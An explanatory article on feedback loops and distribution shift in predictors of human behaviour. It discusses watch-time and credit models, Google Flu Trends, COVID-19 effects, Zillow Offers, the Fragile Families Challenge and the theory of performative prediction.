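# Feedback loops and distribution shift in learned predictors of human behaviour

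## What predictors of human behaviour learn and how their data can change

Learned predictors of human behaviour are statistical models that forecast what people will do from records of what people have done. Video sites use them to predict how long a visitor will watch a clip, lenders to predict who will repay, and hospitals to predict which patients will return soon after discharge. A computer searches for the forecasting rule that best fits the records, instead of a person writing one. The rule works as long as future people and events resemble the recorded ones. They may not, because people change both for reasons of their own and because of the predictions. A forecast that determines what someone sees or pays can affect what that person does next.

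### Building a watch-time predictor

Short-video apps such as TikTok play one clip after another, and a bored user swipes to the next. Since users don't have to click to choose a clip, the number of seconds they watch has become a main sign of interest. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor of watch time for the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. The predictor's inputs, called features, cover the user (demographics, past viewing), the video (length, category, creator) and the moment (time of day, weekday, type of device). The outcome is the watch time in seconds. Past pairs of inputs x and outcomes y make up the training data, and fitting the predictor means searching for a function f whose forecast f(x) is close to y.

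The loss measures how close a forecast is to the outcome, and it grows as the two move apart. Two common choices, the squared error, (y − f(x))², and the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, can produce very different predictors. Suppose ten viewers have identical inputs, so they all get the same forecast. Nine swipe away after 2 seconds, and the tenth watches for 60. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the mean, 7.8 seconds, which matches none of the viewers. The forecast with the smallest absolute error is the median, 2 seconds, which is right for nine viewers and 58 seconds too low for the tenth.

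Real watch times look a good deal like this. In Xiaohongshu's data Zhao and colleagues found a large pile of quick skips near zero, and they note that most watch times are short while a few last much longer. Squared error suits outcomes that scatter evenly around an average, so on data of this shape it can give poor forecasts, above all for the unusual cases. Their own network therefore estimates a whole probability distribution for each pairing of user and video:

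p(t) = ω₀ · λe^(−λt) + ω₁ · N(μ₁, σ₁²) + … + ω_K · N(μ_K, σ_K²)

Here t is the watch time and the weights ω add up to 1. The first term is a curve that falls steeply from zero and represents quick skips, while the others are bell curves that represent longer kinds of viewing. The forecast is the mean of this distribution, so the app still gets one number per clip.

Watch time is an imperfect measure of interest. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) points out that it also depends on the length of the video. Someone who enjoys a 10-second clip to the end has a shorter recorded watch time than someone who abandons a long film after 30 seconds. Some systems record a yes or no instead. The one in *RECAP* (2026) counts an "effective view" when someone watches for more than 7 seconds or to the end, so 8 seconds of a long video counts but 6 seconds does not. If a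 company changed the threshold, its data would suddenly change even if viewers behaved the same way as before.

Deployment means using the fitted predictor on new cases. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described a two-stage system in which one network picked candidate videos and another ranked them. On Kuaishou, a Chinese app with over 400 million daily users, a higher predicted watch time moves a video up the ranking, according to *Personalized Tree-Based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short Video Recommendation* (2025). The predictions therefore affect which videos people get the chance to watch.

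A default-risk score works the same way, but its inputs describe a loan applicant and it predicts a yes-or-no outcome, whether the borrower will repay. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest decision rule, in which the lender approves every applicant whose predicted probability of repayment is above a fixed threshold. The lender may not learn for years whether a borrower repays, and it never observes an outcome for the applicants it turned down.

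Retraining means fitting the predictor again on newly collected data and redeploying it. Video services can do this quickly because each viewing yields its outcome within minutes. *TubiFM* (2026), on a model for a streaming service, reports daily retraining on recent interactions to track shifts in behaviour. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes small local adjustments within the hour, a full update of the model's parameters every hour, and complete retraining after days or weeks if the model's design changes. A lender with five-year loans can't retrain on such recent outcomes, because its newest complete records describe people who borrowed five years ago.

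### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers usually classify these differences using the joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of inputs X and outcome Y. We can write this distribution as P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) is how common each kind of input is and P(Y | X) is how the outcome depends on the input. We can also write it as P(Y) · P(X | Y), where P(Y) is how common each outcome is and P(X | Y) is how inputs are distributed among people with that outcome. The three forms of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

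In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, school holidays bring more teenagers to a video site on weekday afternoons, but each teenager watches as teenagers did before. Unless the predictor is perfect, its accuracy often drops, because it was only a rough fit for teenagers and its errors on them affect many more viewings in July than in May.

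Outcome frequencies can also change, which statisticians call label shift. In a hypothetical example, 60% of a lender's defaulters and 20% of its repayers have a low credit score, and 5% of borrowers default. A low-scoring borrower then defaults with probability 0.03/0.22, or about 14%. If a recession doubles the overall default rate to 10% but the share of low scores within each group stays the same, that probability rises to 0.06/0.24, or 25%. A predictor fitted before the recession would understate the risk by almost half. The only new figure the lender would need to correct it is the current default rate.

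No such shortcut exists for concept drift, a change over time in how the outcome depends on the inputs. For example, a user who watched football clips to the end all season may swipe them away once it is over, even though the history, the clip and the hour are the same as last month. The old records now lead to wrong predictions, and more of them would not help. Writers define the term differently. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses "concept drift" for any change in the process that generates the data, and "concept shift" for a change only in how the outcome depends on the inputs.

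### Atypical people and rare events

An outlier is a case far from most of the training data. In data on human behaviour, it can be an atypical person or a rare event, and the two call for different remedies. Zhao and colleagues describe "picky" users who swipe past video after video until one interests them, and an extreme member of that group would be an atypical person. Such a person is unusual in the same way every day, so their own history can eventually make up for a lack of similar people. A rare event could be a power cut, a bank run, or a two-hour viewing on an app where most viewings last seconds. It can happen to an ordinary user, whose history gives little warning of it.

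Neither kind requires a distribution shift. Outliers are in the training data from the start, but they are few and the loss is an average, so reducing the error on them lowers the loss only slightly. If the predictor's error is ten times as large for 1% of users as for everyone else, the average error rises by only 9%. A shift can make matters worse by making rare cases common, as a financial crisis does with default.

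### Change from outside and change from the predictor

Every example of shift so far would have happened without a predictor. The literature calls such change exogenous, and *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives pandemics and financial crises as typical causes. Endogenous change is caused by deploying the predictor. The two usually occur together, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models each round of data as a weighted mixture of a part that responds to the deployed predictor and a part that changes independently of it. The two kinds of change can be very hard to tell apart from the records alone. If people watch more cooking videos in November, the cause may be the weather, or the ranking may have begun to put cooking videos at the top.

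Endogenous change creates a feedback loop when a predictor's outputs change the data that it later uses or that its operators use to retrain it. Pagan and colleagues sort these loops by where the decision re-enters the process. They checked the scheme against 24 papers on loops in automated decisions and could classify every case, though they acknowledge that finer divisions are possible.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
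|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up for the next prediction | Non-native speakers get poor results from a voice assistant and stop using it |
| Individual | What the person is like | News articles chosen by a recommender move a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | What the inputs record about the person | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score goes up |
| Outcome | What the person does this time | A lender charges a risky applicant more interest, which makes default likelier |
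| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. On a video site, the record of a user's past watch time depends on what the site suggested, which creates a feature loop even if the user's tastes stay the same. If the suggestions also change the user's tastes, there is an individual loop as well. Both loops can also occur when people react deliberately. A student who learns more to get into a college creates an individual loop, while one who only drills for the entrance test creates a feature loop, because only the inputs have changed. Pagan and colleagues call these strategic loops adversarial.

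An outcome loop can occur without any lasting change in anyone. The borrower on the expensive loan may be as careful with money as before but default because the instalments are higher. The loop closes only when that default enters the training data as another example of a risky applicant who failed to pay.

In a model loop, the record can change even if people's behaviour does not, because the organisation sees outcomes only where its own decisions have led it to look. This pattern is called selective recording. For example, police register crime in the districts they patrol. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) states that only recommended items receive feedback in recommender systems. A clip that the predictor wrongly ranked last therefore gets no feedback that could correct the ranking. Retraining by itself does not create this loop. If a lender could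 learn how every applicant would have fared, accepted or not, it could retrain each night without its past decisions determining which outcomes are in its data.

A single lending system can contain all five loops. The terms of a loan may alter the borrower's finances, the borrower's credit score, the chance of default on this loan, the lender's data, and the pool of people who apply next year.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

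The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that changed what it forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins from his argument. A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is now called performative. It can do this only if it reaches people or influences a decision about them.

A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely. For example, if a site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. A self-defeating prediction (many papers write "self-negating") makes its outcome less likely, as when a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to it. The interest-rate case in the table is self-fulfilling. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022)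 describes the reverse case, in which some of the same applicants could repay under a different predictor that assigned lower risk and cheaper loans. An analyst would see a changed relation between inputs and repayment, which is concept drift caused by the lender.

Accuracy is an awkward measure of success when forecasts change the outcomes they predict. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital predictors. One forecasts death, and a high forecast may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the forecast counts as correct. The other forecasts readmission, and a high forecast triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the forecast counts as an error. The readmission predictor therefore looks less accurate when the hospital uses it well. If the hospital then retrains it on those records without noting who received follow-up care, the new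 predictor may rate similar patients as low-risk.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Very few studies observe a whole feedback loop, in which predictions change behaviour, the model is retrained on that behaviour, and the retrained model makes new predictions. Researchers rely on mathematical theory, simulations, controlled experiments, field studies and records of individual cases, each of which covers a different part of the loop.

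A proof can establish how strongly people may respond to a predictor before repeated retraining stops settling down. The result holds for every system that meets the proof's assumptions, but real systems can violate them. For example, the basic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present assumes that deploying the same predictor always produces the same data, whatever came before. This assumption fails when viewers have grown tired of last month's feed, and the proof does not show how much that matters on a given site.

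In a simulation, researchers can run the feedback loop for thousands of rounds and switch parts of it on and off, which they couldn't do with real borrowers. Others can repeat the run exactly. But the researchers have to specify in advance how the simulated people respond. If the program makes viewers drift towards whatever they see, drift in the output is no evidence that real viewers do the same. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, and they also criticise simulations for relying on heavy assumptions and seldom revealing effects that nobody thought to build in.

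Controlled experiments are the best way to show cause. The experimenter randomly assigns people to different predictors, or to none, and compares what they do. Feedback creates two particular difficulties. First, people in one group influence people in the other, by sharing a video or by taking the road the others left free, so the comparison group is never quite unaffected. Statisticians call this a violation of the stable unit treatment value assumption. Second, a test may be too short to capture the feedback. Kuaishou tested a new watch-time predictor on 20% of its traffic for a week, with another 20% on the old one. A week is long enough to see whether people watch more, but far too short to observe a loop that builds up over months of retraining. Laboratory experiments can fit several rounds into an afternoon, but their tasks are small and the volunteers have little at stake.

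Field studies without random assignment follow people while a predictor is in real use, sometimes for years. Researchers can use them to show that behaviour changed after deployment, but cannot easily show that the predictor caused the change, because prices, seasons and news changed too. Outsiders can rarely repeat these studies, since the companies own the data. A good case record, such as an audit, court file or incident report, proves that a particular failure happened and may trace it step by step. Researchers cannot use such records to estimate how often these failures occur, since cases tend to be recorded because something went visibly wrong.

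Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Human-AI Coevolution* that observing a complete feedback loop outside the laboratory would require data from every round on the recommendations people received, what they did in response, and how the platform retrained on those responses. Existing datasets typically record only what people did. They show that someone watched a video, but not what else the site had offered or which earlier recommendations had shaped the choice.

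## Observed failures on rare events and atypical people

Predictors tend to do worst on outliers, partly because they have few outliers to learn from. If 30% of some unusual kind of borrower default, a lender with records of 1,000 such borrowers will almost certainly find a default rate between 26% and 34%. With records of only ten, there is a 15% chance that at most one defaulted, and a predictor fitted to those records would rate the whole group as fairly safe. For rare events, the number of events in the data matters more than the number of people, so a bank with five years of records on a million customers may still have no data from a banking crisis.

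A low average loss can also hide very large errors on a small group. For example, suppose ten of 1,000 families will be evicted within a year, and a predictor gives every family a 1% chance of eviction. Its squared error is 0.01² = 0.0001 for each family that stays and 0.99² ≈ 0.98 for each family that is evicted. The average over all 1,000 is 0.0099, and the ten evicted families account for 99% of the total error. The average is low compared with the worst possible score of 1, even though the predictor doesn't distinguish between any of the families.

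A better predictor might give 50 families, including all ten that face eviction, a 20% chance each and everyone else no chance. A housing charity would much prefer this predictor, since it could visit 50 families instead of 1,000. But the average squared error only falls from 0.0099 to 0.0080, and developers who look only at the average could easily mistake this for a minor improvement.

Sometimes the data cannot determine the forecast for an extreme case. Suppose a shop's customers all visit between one and five times a month and spend £10 on each visit. One rule multiplies the number of visits by £10, and another also caps monthly spending at £50. Both fit the records perfectly, but for a new customer who visits 30 times a month, the first forecasts £300 and the second £50. Statisticians call forecasting beyond the range of the data extrapolation, and the result depends mostly on which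 type of model the developers chose. Unless they designed the predictor to abstain, it returns a number for this customer just as it does for any other.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate, from people's web searches, how many people in the United States were going to the doctor with flu. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already tracked this by publishing the percentage of visits to a network of medical practices that were for a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC's figure came out one to two weeks late, while Google could count searches within a day.

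Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, describe how it worked. The engineers started from weekly counts of 50 million common search queries and kept about 40 whose rises and falls best matched the CDC's figures. They added these up into one number, q, the share of all searches that were about flu. They then estimated p, the proportion of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

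log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · log(q / (1 − q))

Fitting this line means finding only two numbers, a and b, but choosing the queries was riskier because the engineers compared 50 million candidates with fewer than 200 weeks of data. Some queries were bound to fit by accident, or because they were popular in winter for other reasons. Searches about high school basketball, for instance, fitted well, and the engineers had to remove them.

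The model did about as well on a season left out of the fitting as on the others. But that season was also an ordinary one, and the five years of data behind the model contained only seasonal flu, so the test couldn't show how the model would perform in a pandemic.

The swine flu pandemic began a few months after Google Flu Trends launched. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared the service with official surveillance over ten flu seasons. For each outbreak, they calculated the excess, meaning flu-like visits above the normal level for the time of year, and the excess implied by Google's estimates. The New York figures below count emergency department visits.

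| Outbreak | Place | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's excess as a multiple of the official excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original model) | United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Spring 2009 (original model) | New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.02 |
| Autumn 2009 (updated model) | United States | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 (updated model) | United States | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |
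| Winter 2012–13 (updated model) | New York City | 5.9% | 12.7% | 2.96 |

In spring 2009 the original model detected 3% of the national excess in flu-like illness. Its estimates for New York stayed close to normal even when one in seven emergency visits in the city was for flu-like illness.

Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, traced this error to particular searches. Complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, accounted for 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches relative to doctor visits than in earlier years, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked visits closely. The researchers could only suggest reasons for the change. The outbreak began in spring, and people may describe an illness differently in warm weather. People with mild symptoms may also have gone to the doctor more readily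 in the first weeks, which would have increased visits without changing searches. In either case, the relation between searches and visits had changed, so this was concept drift caused by a rare event.

In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries and whose training data included the first wave of the pandemic. The new model's estimates for that wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the old model. (Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, and its maximum is 1.) A model should do well on its own training data, so the autumn wave, most of which came after the launch, was a fairer test. The new model captured about three quarters of the excess in that wave.

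The later failure was in the opposite direction and lasted much longer. From August 2011 to September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the worst week, that of 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. The estimates also crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks too early that season. Anyone who judged the model by correlation would have missed these errors. Its squared correlation with the CDC's weekly figures was 0.90 in 2012–13, because the estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times and correlation doesn't measure whether they are too high throughout.

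#### The dispute over the cause

Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google argued in *Google Disease Trends* that the model's error came from heavy media coverage of flu that winter, which had led worried people to search for it. They already knew that the model was vulnerable to publicity, because when the New York Times printed one of its queries at launch, searches for that query rose immediately. The engineers had therefore built a detector to remove sudden spikes. It was designed to catch bursts lasting three to seven days, as those caused by news stories usually do, and it missed a surge that lasted the whole season.

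The engineers also reran the season with other versions of the model. For the worst week, retraining the existing model on data up to 2012 gave an estimate of 8.21% instead of 10.56%. Another fitting method, the elastic net, gave 5.82%. It assigns each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of the less useful ones. By this reckoning, the failure to retrain accounts for about 40% of that week's error, and much of the rest came from the way the model combined its queries. But the engineers tried these alternatives after the season had gone wrong, so the comparison probably overstates how well they would have worked at the time.

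In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) doubted that the news was the main cause of the overestimates. In the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage that Google blamed, the estimate was already about 65% above the CDC's figure. The 2009 model had also done relatively well during the very heavy press coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. They suspected changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google had begun to suggest additional search terms, and by early 2012 it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Someone with a cold might now make several searches about flu. One team at Google would then have changed the behaviour on which another team's predictor depended, but this would not be a feedback loop, because the flu estimates played no part in the change.

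Nobody outside Google could determine whether news coverage or changes to the search engine caused the errors, because the company never published the full list of queries. Copeland and colleagues defended the secrecy, arguing that publication would distort the searches, as it had in 2008. Both explanations may be partly right. The early errors suggest that news coverage was not the only cause, but the evidence that changes to the search engine contributed is also circumstantial, based on when the changes were made and which kinds of searches rose along with the errors.

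In 2013 Google revised the Flu Trends model to dampen surges linked to news coverage. The estimates for the following season were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. Google revised the model again in 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

#### Comparison with a simple rule

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Flu Trends with about the simplest forecast possible, that this week's percentage will equal the CDC's figure for last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, this rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Flu Trends by 0.38. The rule worked well during the swine flu outbreak because it doesn't use older data, which could be misleading. When an outbreak begins, its forecasts are a week behind and then catch up.

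Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, partly defend the service. They point out that earlier comparisons used the CDC's final figures, which health officials don't have at the time, because some practices report late and the CDC revises its numbers for weeks afterwards. The objection is fair, but the simple rule still did better when Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with the CDC's first published figures, for the weeks in which these exist. Its average error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.42 for Flu Trends.

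Kandula and Shaman fitted a second model that corrected each new Google estimate using the CDC figures and Google estimates from the preceding weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were closer to the final figures than the CDC's own early figures were. The correction worked because, as Lazer and colleagues had found, an overestimate one week tended to be followed by another the next. The searches therefore contained useful information about flu, even in the worst season. Every week the CDC published figures that would have revealed the error, but Google's engineers had chosen not to use them in the estimates.

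Kandula and Shaman found that errors were generally larger in states with fewer than 6 million people than in the most populous states. This may be because Google reports a query as zero when its count falls below a minimum, as rare queries in small states can, which gives the model less data.

### The first months of COVID-19

In March 2020 another pandemic disrupted predictors in many industries at once. Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, used one to tell customers whether a product would be in stock at a particular store. Fortune (2020) reported that, from the middle of that month, the accuracy of a metric for how many items are found in a store fell from 93% to 61%, and the engineers realised that they had to retrain the predictor. Fortune attributed the company's difficulties to a drastic change in customer behaviour. That is very plausible, but stock also depends on deliveries,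 and a single accuracy figure can't distinguish the effect of shoppers buying more from that of suppliers delivering less.

*Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (2024) gives a more controlled comparison of three predictors of where a person would go next. The first used the person's own past movements, the second used the movements of people in general, and the third combined the two. The researchers trained all three on journeys recorded up to 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and tested them on the following five months. They counted a forecast as correct if the person's actual destination was among the predictor's five highest-ranked places.

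By July and August, the individual predictor had lost 44% of its accuracy. The collective predictor lost 4.5% on average between the first month and the last, and the combined one 5.3%. This is probably because a commuter's history is of little use once the office has closed, while the places people generally go from a given spot change less. Relying on personal history helps with atypical people, but it was a weakness in this rare event. However, the test months all fall within the pandemic, so some of the loss may be the normal decline of a predictor that nobody had retrained since March.

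Behaviour doesn't always return to its earlier pattern when such an event ends. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, plotted the electricity use of a building complex in central Melbourne alongside pedestrian counts from across the city. Both shifted markedly during the first lockdown, and neither fully returned to its earlier pattern after the restrictions ended. A predictor fitted to data from before the pandemic or from the lockdown would then have been fitted to a pattern that no longer held. The plot covers only one complex in one city, and it doesn't measure how much the change reduced the accuracy of any forecast.

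### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought homes, renovated them and sold them on. To make an offer, it had to forecast what a future buyer would pay. In the third quarter of 2021, after a steep rise in house prices, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In early November the company announced it would close the programme and cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400.

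In its results for that quarter, Zillow (2021) reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought.

These figures measure the failure only indirectly. Zillow had not yet sold most of the homes it bought that quarter, so the $304 million is the gap between what it paid for them and a newer forecast of what they would sell for. That forecast might also have been wrong, so the error in the original forecasts could be measured only from the eventual sale prices.

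Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the closure on house prices, which he said had proved far more unpredictable than the company had anticipated. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company also said that the programme could only make consistent profits at a very large scale, which would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that when Zillow stopped signing new contracts a few weeks earlier, it cited a backlog of renovations and a lack of operational capacity. The backlog and the forecasting problem could have been connected, because if a home waits months for builders, the company has to forecast its price months further ahead.

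A buyer in Zillow's position can also lose money on forecasts that are right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the company offers the predicted value for each, $420,000 for one and $380,000 for the other. If both owners know what their homes are worth, only the first will accept, and the company loses $20,000 even though its two errors cancel out. Economists call this adverse selection. Zillow's published losses would look much the same whether the market had turned unexpectedly, its offers had been too generous from the start, or owners had mainly accepted the offers that were too high. The losses are therefore limited evidence of what was wrong with the forecasts.

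### Life outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge

In the flu, pandemic and housing cases, the world changed after the developers had fitted their predictors. Predictors can also do badly on individuals when nothing has changed, as a large prediction contest called the Fragile Families Challenge showed. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, and visited many of the homes to test the children and observe the neighbourhood.

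The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been through an eviction
- how much material hardship the household suffered
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

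For half of the families, participants could also train their models on the outcomes. The organisers held back the other half's outcomes for scoring and kept some of them secret until the contest ended, so nobody could tune a model to the families that decided the result. Both halves came from the same study and the same years, so distribution shift is unlikely to explain poor scores. The contest ran from March to August 2017, and 160 teams made valid submissions, many using machine-learning methods designed mainly for accuracy.

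The organisers scored each submission by comparing its squared error with that of a forecast that gives every family the average from the training data:

R² = 1 − (sum of (y − ŷ)²) / (sum of (y − ȳ)²)

Here y is a family's outcome, ŷ is the team's forecast for that family, ȳ is the average in the training data, and both sums run over the families held back to the end. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the average scores 0. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, an R² of 0.2 means the root-mean-square error is only 11% smaller than if the team had guessed the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.05 means it is under 3% smaller.

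For comparison, the organisers fitted a standard regression model with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the time of the birth, and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. The best submissions were only somewhat more accurate than this model, and many were less accurate. Simple rules have also predicted other individual behaviour well. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a study of an airline and a clothing firm in which managers assumed that a customer would buy again only if they had bought in the past nine months. The rule was wrong about 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, while a statistical model fitted to past purchases was wrong about 27% and 25%.

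The teams in the Challenge used many different methods, but their forecasts were very similar. For every outcome, even the two most divergent submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining the submissions therefore brought little improvement. All the teams predicted most families well and did badly on the same few. These families tended to be far from average, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large where the event had happened and small otherwise.

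When the data contain little information about an outcome, a predictor that minimises squared error keeps all its forecasts near the average, so the families with the most extreme outcomes will have the largest errors whatever else is true of them. Large errors therefore don't establish that these families were strange in some way the models couldn't handle. In the eviction example at the start of this section, the families that lost their homes account for 99% of the error, and nothing else about them need be unusual. A family can be typical when the child is 9 and have an exceptional year when the child is 15, in which case the event is unusual but the family is not. To find out whether the families themselves were atypical, researchers would have to check whether the badly predicted ones also stood out in the earlier data.

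Salganik and colleagues stress that they tested six outcomes with one set of variables on one group of people, and that results may differ for other data or shorter gaps between the inputs and the outcome. The scores therefore don't show that life in general is unpredictable. The teams also had no genetic or geographic information, which the organisers had removed for privacy reasons. A forecast of a rare event can be useful even if its R² is low. The predictor that narrowed 1,000 families down to 50 has an R² of only 0.19, but it could still help a housing charity.

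How accurate a forecast needs to be therefore depends on how it will be used. Offering help to 50 families when ten need it wastes some visits. A child-protection agency that removed children on the same forecast would be wrong about 40 of the 50 families. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check, before adopting a complex predictor, whether it is accurate enough for the decision and whether it outperforms a simple model or an expert.

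## Theory of retraining on data the predictor has influenced

The failures described so far can all happen even if the predictions affect nobody. When predictions affect people, retraining becomes harder because each new predictor changes the data that the next one has to fit. Theorists have studied whether this process eventually settles on a predictor, and whether that predictor is a good one.

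### Forecasts that come true after publication

Morgenstern argued that published forecasts change the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he concluded from this that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. Adjusting a forecast for people's reaction doesn't obviously solve the problem, since they would then react to the adjusted forecast.

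In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied public forecasts of prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. They showed that if outcomes respond continuously to a public forecast, without sudden jumps, there is at least one forecast that will still come true if published.

Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the share the candidate then receives. If R is continuous, at least one forecast equals the result that follows it. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or positive when ŷ = 0, because a vote share can't be below 0, and zero or negative when ŷ = 1, because it can't be above 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero for some forecast between 0 and 1, inclusive.

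For example, suppose there is a mild bandwagon effect and R(ŷ) = 0.44 + 0.2ŷ. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 54%, the candidate will get 54.8%, but a forecast of 55% will be exactly right.

The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but the pollster can't find it without knowing how voters respond. There may also be several such forecasts. If depositors withdraw their money when they expect a bank to fail and leave it otherwise, a forecast of either failure or survival could come true.

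Continuity can fail when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 50%, the help always works, and students who don't get it always drop out. No forecast can then be right. If the school predicts that everyone will drop out, it helps them all and they all stay. A predictor retrained on that year's records forecasts no dropouts, so nobody gets help and everyone drops out. The predicted risk alternates between 1 and 0 for as long as the school keeps retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use the same mathematical example, without the school, in the paper that founded the theory of performative prediction.

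### Stable and optimal points

An election forecast is one number, whereas a predictor makes a separate forecast for each person and usually can't be right about all of them. To handle this case, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the distribution map. It assigns to each possible predictor the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying it. If θ stands for the predictor's parameters, the numbers that fitting determines, then D(θ) is the distribution of the data it produces. The average loss on that distribution is the performative risk:

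PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one record, consisting of a person's inputs and outcome, ℓ is the loss, and E denotes the average. The parameters affect this average in two ways, since they determine both the forecasts and the data. Ordinary retraining takes account only of the forecasts. It treats the data produced by the current predictor, θ_t, as fixed and looks for the best fit to them:

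θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

A stable point is a predictor that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces. An optimal point is a predictor with the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that the two can differ.

The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + bθX, where X is either 1 or −1 and b is the feedback strength. The predictor forecasts this probability as 1/2 + θX. Heads could mean that a viewer finishes a clip, and X could be the type of clip. Then μX is the difference in appeal between the two types, and bθX is the effect of the site displaying a clip more or less prominently because of its forecast. The results below use squared error as the loss, with μ = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

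| Predictor | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | Actual probability for X = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to data from before deployment | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| After one retraining | 0.220 | 72.0% | 72.2% | 0.2007 |
| After two retrainings | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Stable point, μ/(1 − b) | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal point, μ/(1 − 2b) | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

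Each retraining reduces the distance to the stable point by a factor of ten, so the predictor hardly changes after the second. At the stable point, the forecasts match the observed frequencies. The optimal predictor overstates the chance of heads by 2.5 percentage points when X = 1, but its average error is lower because its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If feedback changed only the average outcome and not how much outcomes vary, the stable and optimal predictors in this example would be the same.

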